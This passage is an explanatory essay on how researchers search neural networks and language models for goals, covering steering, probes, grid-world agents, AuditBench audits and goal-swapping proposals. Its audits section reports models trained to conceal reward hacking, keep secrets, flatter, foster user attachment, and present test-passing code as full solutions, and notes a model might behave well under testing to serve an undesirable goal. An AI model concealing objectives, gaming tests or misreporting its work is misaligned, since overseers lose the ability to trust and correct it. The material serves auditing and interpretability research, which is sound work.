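Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a language model's hidden states contain separate information about whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it, and that the two don't always correlate strongly. Steering towards harmfulness could lead to refusal, as expected if recognising harm normally contributes to refusing. But in a task designed to distinguish them, steering along the harmfulness direction and steering along the refusal direction had opposite effects.

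A detector for harmful requests would therefore not reliably show what the model was about to do. Likewise, an inattentive toad's prey detectors can respond selectively to a worm while the toad sits still.

Models also decline questions they can't answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" as they answered factual questions, and looked at questions where a model's first answer was wrong and none of five further attempts was right. Steering increased the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points when the model had repeated its wrong answer in at most two of those attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when it had repeated the answer in at least four. The effect of the same steering evidently depends on how strongly the model already favours an answer.

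### A language model in a grid world

These experiments concern single concepts, and few involve a task that a model could pursue over many steps. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such a task in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a map made of text symbols and prompted it to move from A to G in as few steps as possible without entering walls. At each step, the model received the current map, wrote out some reasoning and chose to go up, down, left or right.

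The maps ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to dense mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest maps and 79 per cent on the largest. In open rooms the figure was 100 per cent, and in the densest mazes it was 67 per cent. Reflecting or rotating a map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference in 300 comparisons. The model therefore wasn't simply heading for a particular corner, as the maze network sometimes did.

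In another version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The prompt included an instruction to go to the key before the door if a door was in the way, so the model may have been following that instruction one step at a time, even though moving away from G to fetch a key looks like better evidence of a goal than the toad's walk round the fence.

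The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, so non-optimal moves towards the key made up about 2 per cent of all moves. Some of those could have been chance, since a random wrong move will often bring the model closer to the key.

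In a third version, two equally short paths led to G, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues do not report how often it took the same path when there was no key, so part of the 67 per cent could reflect a preference for that path. The model reached G in 71 per cent of runs with the key and 76 per cent without it.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests also collected more keys than they could use, but keys had been scarce during their training. A simpler possibility is that the language model was responding to its prompt, which described how keys work and stressed the need to pick one up, even when the map had no door. Repeating the experiment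 with a prompt that mentioned neither keys nor doors, or with an unfamiliar object in place of the key, would help distinguish these explanations.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers read its hidden states just before it began to reason and just after it finished. They trained a probe to predict, from a hidden state and a square's coordinates, whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They then applied the probe to every square to produce a map.

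A linear probe classified only 39 per cent of squares correctly on 11 by 11 maps, but a small neural network classified 76 per cent correctly. The neural network located the agent and the goal well, though it often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal and identified walls poorly. On the largest maps, its best guess for the agent or the goal was still less than two steps from the true position on average.

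The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Reasoning changed what they could recover:

| What the researchers tried to read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Number of steps to the goal | Wrong by 3.2 steps on average | Wrong by 2.7 steps on average |

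The hidden states contained more information about the whole map before the model reasoned, and more about the next move afterwards. For plans of five or more moves, the decoder did better with the earlier hidden states. It got the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, though, because routes are often straight and a decoder could learn which sequences are common. The result suggests that the model has a rough plan, but does not establish that the plan is several moves long.

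Decoded maps can also help to interpret a model's mistakes. If the decoded map places the goal two squares to the left of its real position, the model may make a move that is wrong on the real map but right on the decoded one. On average, 58 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of its failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

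Checking the model's mistakes against the decoded map is a useful way to distinguish poor information from the lack of a goal. But in open space, two of the four possible moves usually bring an agent closer to any given square, so many mistakes would fit the decoded map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real map better than the decoded one (87 against 83 per cent on average), which suggests that the decoded map lacks some of the information the model uses.

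Information about the goal can be readable from the model's hidden states without guiding its moves, so the researchers tried to change that information. They created pairs of maps that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and in which moves were best. They then copied hidden states from the model's run on one map into its run on the other.

Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the points where the probes had found the map. Copying every layer at once changed the move, but only at the map's tokens or at the last token before the answer. When both maps required the same move, copying left it unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the procedure did not simply disrupt the model.

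Neither of the successful edits isolates a representation of the goal that the model uses to choose a move. Replacing every layer at the map's tokens gives the later stages much the same information as a different map would, and replacing every layer just before the answer largely transfers the other answer. The model can attend to the map as it reasons, so the blurred map that the probe finds at the end of the prompt may be a by-product.

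The probe for the goal's location detects a square that the prompt both marks with a G and describes as the goal, so the probe could be responding to the letter, to the model's target, or to both. If the model were told to avoid G and go to K, a probe that tracks the target should point to K, while one that tracks the letter should still point to G.

### Audits of hidden objectives

Researchers know what goal they gave the model in the grid world, but an auditor has to find an objective that nobody has disclosed. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from its training signal in ways its developers did not intend (reward hacking), and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered it.

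This shows that people can find a concealed objective, but not how much evidence from inside the model contributed to a team's success. A team also can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it one extra tool at a time.

They created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained the behaviour into half of the versions with example conversations and into the other half with invented documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess. The auditor questioned each model, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

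With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a third model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. None of the tools that read or changed the target's internal activity did as well. Steering the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because it often led the target to admit to faults it didn't have. Sparse-autoencoder features helped little overall.

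Access to features did help in one case. Some models had learned to express scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. In one group of these, the auditor found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with access to features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. The auditor used them to choose a topic, then asked about particular policies until the model's answers showed that it opposed AI regulation but not regulation in other areas. A model with a hidden bias in favour of AI regulation might well have activated features for AI governance too. Two tools that did not use the model's internals led to success in 15 of 16 runs.

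In another case, some models given an impossible programming problem wrote code that produced the expected answers to the known tests and presented it as a full solution. The active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. The feature matched the topic, but that was not enough to identify the behaviour, because the feature would also be active in a model that solved such problems honestly.

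A more capable auditor might have used the same features better, and Sheshadri and colleagues regard the gap between having evidence and using it as a finding in itself. They also collected the features from only 50 general prompts, so they might have missed features that activate only in special circumstances.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of extracting information from models trained to keep a secret, and found a related problem. Evidence from inside a model could reveal a secret the model did not state. But this evidence was present in only some responses, because a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret. Failing to find a feature in one response therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

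Even a successful audit in AuditBench identifies a behaviour, which may or may not serve a goal. A model that always flatters its users may be doing so out of habit. AuditBench describes another model as secretly wanting users to become attached to it and steering conversations to that end. The benchmark tests whether the model steers conversations this way, but not whether it would change its approach if a user stayed detached, or stop once the user became attached.

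## How to search a network for a goal

Three very small networks show which experiments can tell a cue from a goal. Each plays a simplified CoinRun and calculates a push to the right. The agent moves right if the push is positive, moves left if it is negative, and stays put if it is zero. The networks have three signals to work with:

- *c*, the activity of a coin unit, is +1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left.
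- *e* is +1 if the end of the level is to the right and −1 if it is to the left.
- *h* is 1 while the agent still needs coins and 0 afterwards.

The push is 2*ch* in network A, 2*e* in network B and 2*c* in network C. In training, the coin and the end are always to the right and the agent always needs coins, so all three signals equal 1 and the push is 2 in every network. If a researcher then shows the networks coins on both sides, a probe will find the same coin unit in each.

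Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use the term "training-compatible goal set" for all goals consistent with the training rewards. Here the set includes collecting coins while the agent needs them, reaching the end of the level, and going to coins regardless of need. The following tests go beyond the training levels.

| Test | Network A (2*ch*) | Network B (2*e*) | Network C (2*c*) |
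|---|---|---|---|
| None (training) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin moved to the left | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Need switched off | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin unit forced to −1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

A researcher can tell the three networks apart by moving the coin, which distinguishes B from the other two, and switching off the need, which distinguishes A from the other two.

Forcing the coin unit shows that A and C use it and B does not. It does not distinguish A from C, because 2*ch* and 2*c* are equal whenever *h* is 1. To distinguish them, the researcher has to force the unit while the need is off, which gives 0 in A and −2 in C.

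With the need off, forcing the unit makes no difference to network A, so a researcher who tested A only in that state would wrongly conclude that the unit has no effect on its behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses two simple circuits to explain why the result of altering one part of a network depends on the state of the rest. If an output requires two signals together, breaking either one stops it, but repairing one does nothing while the other is still broken. If either signal is enough, repairing one restores the output, but breaking one does nothing while the other still works.

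Forcing the unit is a separate test from moving the coin, even though the results so far are the same, because moving a coin changes every unit that responds to coins. Suppose a fourth network has a second coin unit, *k*, and its push is *c* + *k*. Moving the coin to the left gives −2, while forcing only *c* to −1 gives 0. The difference shows that the network has another way of detecting coins.

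### Five steps

For a real network, these tests become part of a longer procedure:

1. **Vary the cue and keep the state fixed.** Move, hide or replace the coin, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.
2. **Vary the state and keep the cue fixed.** Make the coin worthless or unnecessary while it stays in view.
3. **Alter the unit.** Change the detector's activity and leave the picture alone, in more than one state.
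4. **Block the usual means.** Put an obstacle in the way, so that the agent can reach the coin only by doing something different.
5. **Follow the readout.** Trace how the detector's activity reaches the action, if it does.

Network A responds to both the coin and the need for it, but it fails when something blocks its usual way of getting the coin. If the coin is to the right but the only route to it starts with a step to the left, A still pushes right and runs into the wall. B and C do the same. A is therefore more like a mousetrap with a safety catch than an animal that looks for another way to its food. A network that took the detour would be a better candidate for having a goal, although Ingle's explanation of the toad at the fence shows that a simple rule can also produce a detour.

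The value that a researcher forces on a unit also matters. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes three common choices: zero, the unit's average over many inputs, and its value on a different input. In network A, the coin unit's average over the training levels is 1, which is already its value, so replacing its activity with the average would change nothing and the unit would seem unused. The coin unit is never zero. The formulas here still work with zero, but a real network may respond to unfamiliar values in ways that reveal little about its normal behaviour. Copying the value −1 from a picture with the coin on the left avoids both problems.

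The last step is to look beyond the detector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that features describe activity in isolation, but many behaviours arise from several components that interact across layers. Researchers call such a set a circuit.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* finds circuits by working backwards from the output. It tests which incoming connections matter, then repeats the test on the units those connections come from. In network B this leads to *e* and never reaches the coin unit. In network A it leads to both *c* and *h*, so it also finds the signal for need, which a search for coin detectors alone would miss.

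A traced circuit may not be the only one that explains a network's behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Nobody can list all the candidates in a large network, so a traced circuit is best treated as a hypothesis to test on new inputs.

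### What behaviour leaves open

Moving the coin and switching off the need were enough to identify the three small networks without looking inside them. This worked because there were only three candidates. In an unfamiliar system, many combinations of goals and beliefs can fit the same behaviour.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict about a system in a new setting. It assumes that the system has a model of the world, that the system chooses whatever this model predicts will turn out best, and that the model's predictions were correct in the setting where the observer watched the system.

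Bellot and colleagues give an example in which a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call a tablet and an injection. Patients' health also depends on their blood pressure. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at a good level. The example includes two world models that match on everything the observer has seen but differ on the new patients.

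| Patients | Healthy after the tablet | Healthy after the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Observed so far | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, according to the other model | 80% | 40% |

A system with one model would give the new patients injections, and a system with the other would give them tablets, though both aim to make patients healthy. An observer who saw a system switch from injections to tablets might think its goal had changed, when it was acting on a belief that hadn't affected its behavior before.

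The observer can rule out the tablet only if the injection's worst case is better than the tablet's best case. In the worst case, the injection helps only the patients who already had good blood pressure and became healthy. In the best case, the tablet helps the corresponding patients and also everyone whose blood pressure was poor. The condition is therefore

*P*(healthy and good pressure, injection) > *P*(healthy and good pressure, tablet) + *P*(poor pressure, tablet).

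In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out the tablet. Suppose instead that only 10 per cent of the observed patients had poor blood pressure and the left side was 0.8. The right side would then be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the observer could be sure that the system would not choose the tablet. An observer learns more about how a system will act in a new setting if similar cases were common in the old one.

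These calculations also assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to improve. Bellot and colleagues show that if the system has learned to pursue a stand-in for the intended outcome, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, its past behaviour rules out no choice in the new setting. The observer can do better by assuming that the stand-in and the intended outcome usually go together, but the predictions are still less precise than if the observer knew the goal.

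*General agents contain world models* (2025) is more optimistic about finding out what an agent believes. It argues that an agent flexible enough to reach many goals must have learned a model of its environment, and gives an algorithm that recovers this model with limited error. The recovered model could help predict which treatment a flexible medical system would choose. But a world model covers what the agent expects to happen, so an observer would still need to find out which possible outcome it pursues.

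An observer who can design the settings has an advantage over one who only watches. Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent always makes the best choice for its goal. They doubt that language models meet these assumptions. They add that a system with an undesirable goal might behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal. Looking inside the system could then help, if researchers know what to look for.

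### Where the comparison with animals fails

Networks are much easier to record from than animals. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that researchers can collect every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without laboratory work. They can also repeat a test exactly, whereas a toad that has watched a strip for several minutes may have begun to habituate.

However, complete recordings don't guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that early home computers and game consoles used. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

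*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes disabling one transistor at a time in a simulated chip and checking whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might call a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". But transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and a transistor that only one of the three games needs may well be necessary for a fourth.

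The same mistake is possible in network A. Setting *h* to 0 stops the agent from going to coins, but calling *h* a coin-seeking unit would be premature, because in a larger network it might control several other activities too. The toad's striatum likewise isn't specific to food.

Jonas and Kording also measured how often each transistor switched on at different levels of screen brightness. A few were strongly tuned to particular levels, much as neurons can be. But the ones they examined more closely had no direct role in setting the brightness. Their activity probably correlated with brightness because both varied with the stage of the game.

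We should be careful about applying these results to brains, as Jonas and Kording say, because neurons have far more inputs than transistors and nobody designed a brain. A trained network lies between a chip and a brain, because researchers can reach every part of it but no engineer chose what each part would do. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can come close to this in a network by using pairs of pictures that differ only in where the coin is.

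Varying the state is harder, because a network may have no counterpart to hunger. In the example, *h* exists only because we added it. The original CoinRun agents always had a coin to reach, so nothing in their training required a signal for need. An instruction or an earlier part of the conversation may function like hunger in a language model, as may past events in an agent with memory.

In the maze game Heist, an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, to reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, reports that some channels in the first layer of a network trained on the game detect particular items. Five of them identify blue keys with more than 90 per cent accuracy. But which item the agent heads for depends on what it has already collected,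 somewhat as an animal's goal depends on its needs. In one later layer, activations are strongly negative around places that the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero when it collects the item there.

The thesis tested this in a maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any item. The agent took the blue key in 93 per cent of runs. When the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in that layer, the agent took the green key in 94 per cent. The addition may imitate a later stage of the game, when the agent already has the blue key. If so, it changes the agent's state while the picture stays the same, as the second step of the procedure requires. However, subtracting 5.8 made the agent take the red key in about half the runs, which this explanation doesn't predict. Such large changes can also push activations outside their normal range.

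In another test, setting the activations in one region to zero made the agent avoid that region, whichever item was there. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes the negative activations as suppressing later targets. But removing suppression should attract the agent, so the activations seem more likely to mark places it has yet to visit. The edit may therefore make an item seem already collected, much as subtracting the cheese vector seemed to hide the cheese from the maze network.

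In the later layers of the Heist network, the same channels respond to all three keys and the gem, at a different level for each, so it would be misleading to call one of them a green-key unit. The network's need is also not quite like a toad's hunger. A key disappears from the maze once the agent collects it, so the picture shows which keys the agent still needs. A worm looks the same whether or not the toad has eaten, so an experimenter can change the toad's hunger without changing the cue.

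### Swapping one goal for another

Jonas and Kording describe a demanding standard for understanding part of a brain, which is to know what it does precisely enough to replace it with an artificial part. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) describes a proposal for controlling AI systems, "Just Retarget the Search", that suggests a similar standard for goals.

The proposal assumes that a capable AI system will develop a general search process, which can work out how to reach any target it is given. It also assumes that the system will have an internal concept of what people want from it, such as following the user's intentions. Researchers would locate both, then make the concept the target of the search. Wentworth accepts that either assumption could be false, and that people would still have to choose the right target.

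This suggests that researchers have found a system's goal if they can swap it for another and the system then pursues the new one just as skilfully. This test is much stricter than detection, but passing it doesn't show that a system has a goal. Network C passes, because replacing *c* with *e* in its formula, 2*c*, turns it into network B, which runs to the end of the level as reliably as C ran to coins. Yet C went to coins whether it needed them or not, and couldn't get round a wall to reach one. The swap changes which cue the network follows.

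A real experiment produced a similar result. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) studied a network with about 5 million connection strengths that played Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes could predict from the network's activity what the agent seemed to be pursuing. But probes that received only the network's input did about as well, so these probes detected no extra information about goals in the activity. Steering with the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue anything else.

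Changing the connections worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the network on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted some of the changed connections into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of them was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. Even so, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* concludes that the network has "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-term planning that an experimenter could redirect. The transplant may have strengthened responses that were already useful for killing cows.

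A system may also have a goal that nobody can swap for another. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines a search through possible moves with shortcuts that help only with winning. If someone gave it the goal of having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its shortcuts for judging positions would be useless and its endgame table would need recalculating. It would pursue the new goal badly, but we wouldn't conclude that it had never been trying to win.

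Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings, not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a place is a useful guide wherever that place is. He also points out that people can work out how to do a wide variety of new tasks. How well the criterion works therefore depends on how much of a system's skill is specific to its present goal, which researchers don't know before they try the swap.

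*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) distinguishes finding the part of an agent that sets its target from knowing how the agent encodes the new goal. A swap will fail if the researcher edits the wrong part, but also if they edit the right part and write the new goal in the wrong code.

### Starting from a detector

Defenders of the search for detectors can reply that detectors show researchers where to intervene. Mini and colleagues knew which activations to change in the maze network because they had found channels that tracked the cheese's location. Testing combinations of activations at random would have been hopeless.

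Looking for a detector can also help explain why a network fails. Network B detects the coin but runs past it. Another network might run past the coin because it can't distinguish coins from the background. Varying the coin's position in training might correct B, but the other network would first have to learn to recognise coins. Without looking for a coin detector, researchers might not be able to tell which problem a network has.

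The weakness of this approach is that researchers tend to look for detectors of things they have already thought of. In the Heist network, probes and sparse autoencoders showed which channels responded to which items, but the changes in activity as the agent collected the items became clear only when the researcher followed whole games. Tracing connections both forwards from a detector and backwards from the action is therefore safer. The two traces never meet in network B, but in network A they meet where *c* is multiplied by *h*, so the next thing to test is the need.
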